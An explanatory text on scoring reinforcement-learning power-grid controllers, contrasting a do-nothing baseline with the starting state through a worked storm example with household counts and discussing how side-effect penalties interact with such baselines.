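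The 2022 competition also gave the do-nothing controller a score of zero. The score combined the costs of lost energy, the controller's actions and any blackout, according to Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*. They call a positive score "already pretty good", which is fair given how hard the task was. But *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also recommends comparing controllers with a greedy one, which simulates the next time step and picks the action that looks best.

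### Starting state or outcome of inaction?

Suppose a power network is supplying 100,000 homes when a storm arrives at noon. If nobody acts, 40,000 homes will still have power at 8 p.m. With an agent in control, 60,000 will, and with the best possible controller, 90,000 would.

Measured from the outcome of inaction, the agent saved 20,000 of a possible 50,000 homes, so its share of headroom is 40%. But 40,000 homes that had power at noon have none in the evening. Both statements are true, and they fit together like this:

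(agent − start) = (agent − inaction) + (inaction − start)

−40,000 = 20,000 − 60,000

The agent's effect was to save 20,000 homes. The storm would have cut off 60,000 without it.

Zero can't be set at the starting state here because even the best controller ends up below it. The headroom would be negative, and the worst agents would get the highest shares. Reports should therefore give the change since the start as a number of homes, alongside the share.

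An agent can score below the do-nothing baseline without making anything worse than it was at the start, if things would have improved without the agent. In the grid world that Marklund and colleagues use as an example, the baseline value is 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from keeping the starting state as it is, and about 3.7 comes from improvements that people would go on to make. An agent that froze everything in its starting state would be 3.7 below the baseline, which is a degree of catastrophe of 47% on their measure.

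The outcome of inaction is the right baseline for deciding whether to use an agent, because the agent shouldn't be blamed for harm or credited with improvements that would have happened without it. Comparing the result with the starting state shows whether people are better off than before. The two baselines are the same when nothing changes unless the agent acts, as with a document waiting for an edit.

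The same distinction matters when an agent is trained against a do-nothing baseline. Marklund and colleagues note that some methods for avoiding side effects penalise an agent for changing what would have happened had it done nothing. If a power network is failing, preventing a blackout is such a change, so a penalty that didn't allow for this would discourage the agent from doing its job.

The starting state is usually easy to measure, but the outcome of inaction may not be. In a simulation, a benchmark can run a do-nothing controller through the same storm. In a real city the storm happens only once, so the figure of 40,000 homes would be an estimate, and an estimate that is too pessimistic makes any agent look better. If the true figure were 55,000, the agent would have saved only 5,000 homes, or 14% of the headroom.

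The do-nothing baseline also depends on when the outcome is measured. Ten minutes into the storm, nearly all the homes might have power whatever anyone did, so doing nothing would still leave things close to the starting state. A report on this agent could say, "A score of zero means that 40,000 homes had power at 8 p.m., the estimated number if nobody had acted. At noon, before the storm, 100,000 homes had power."
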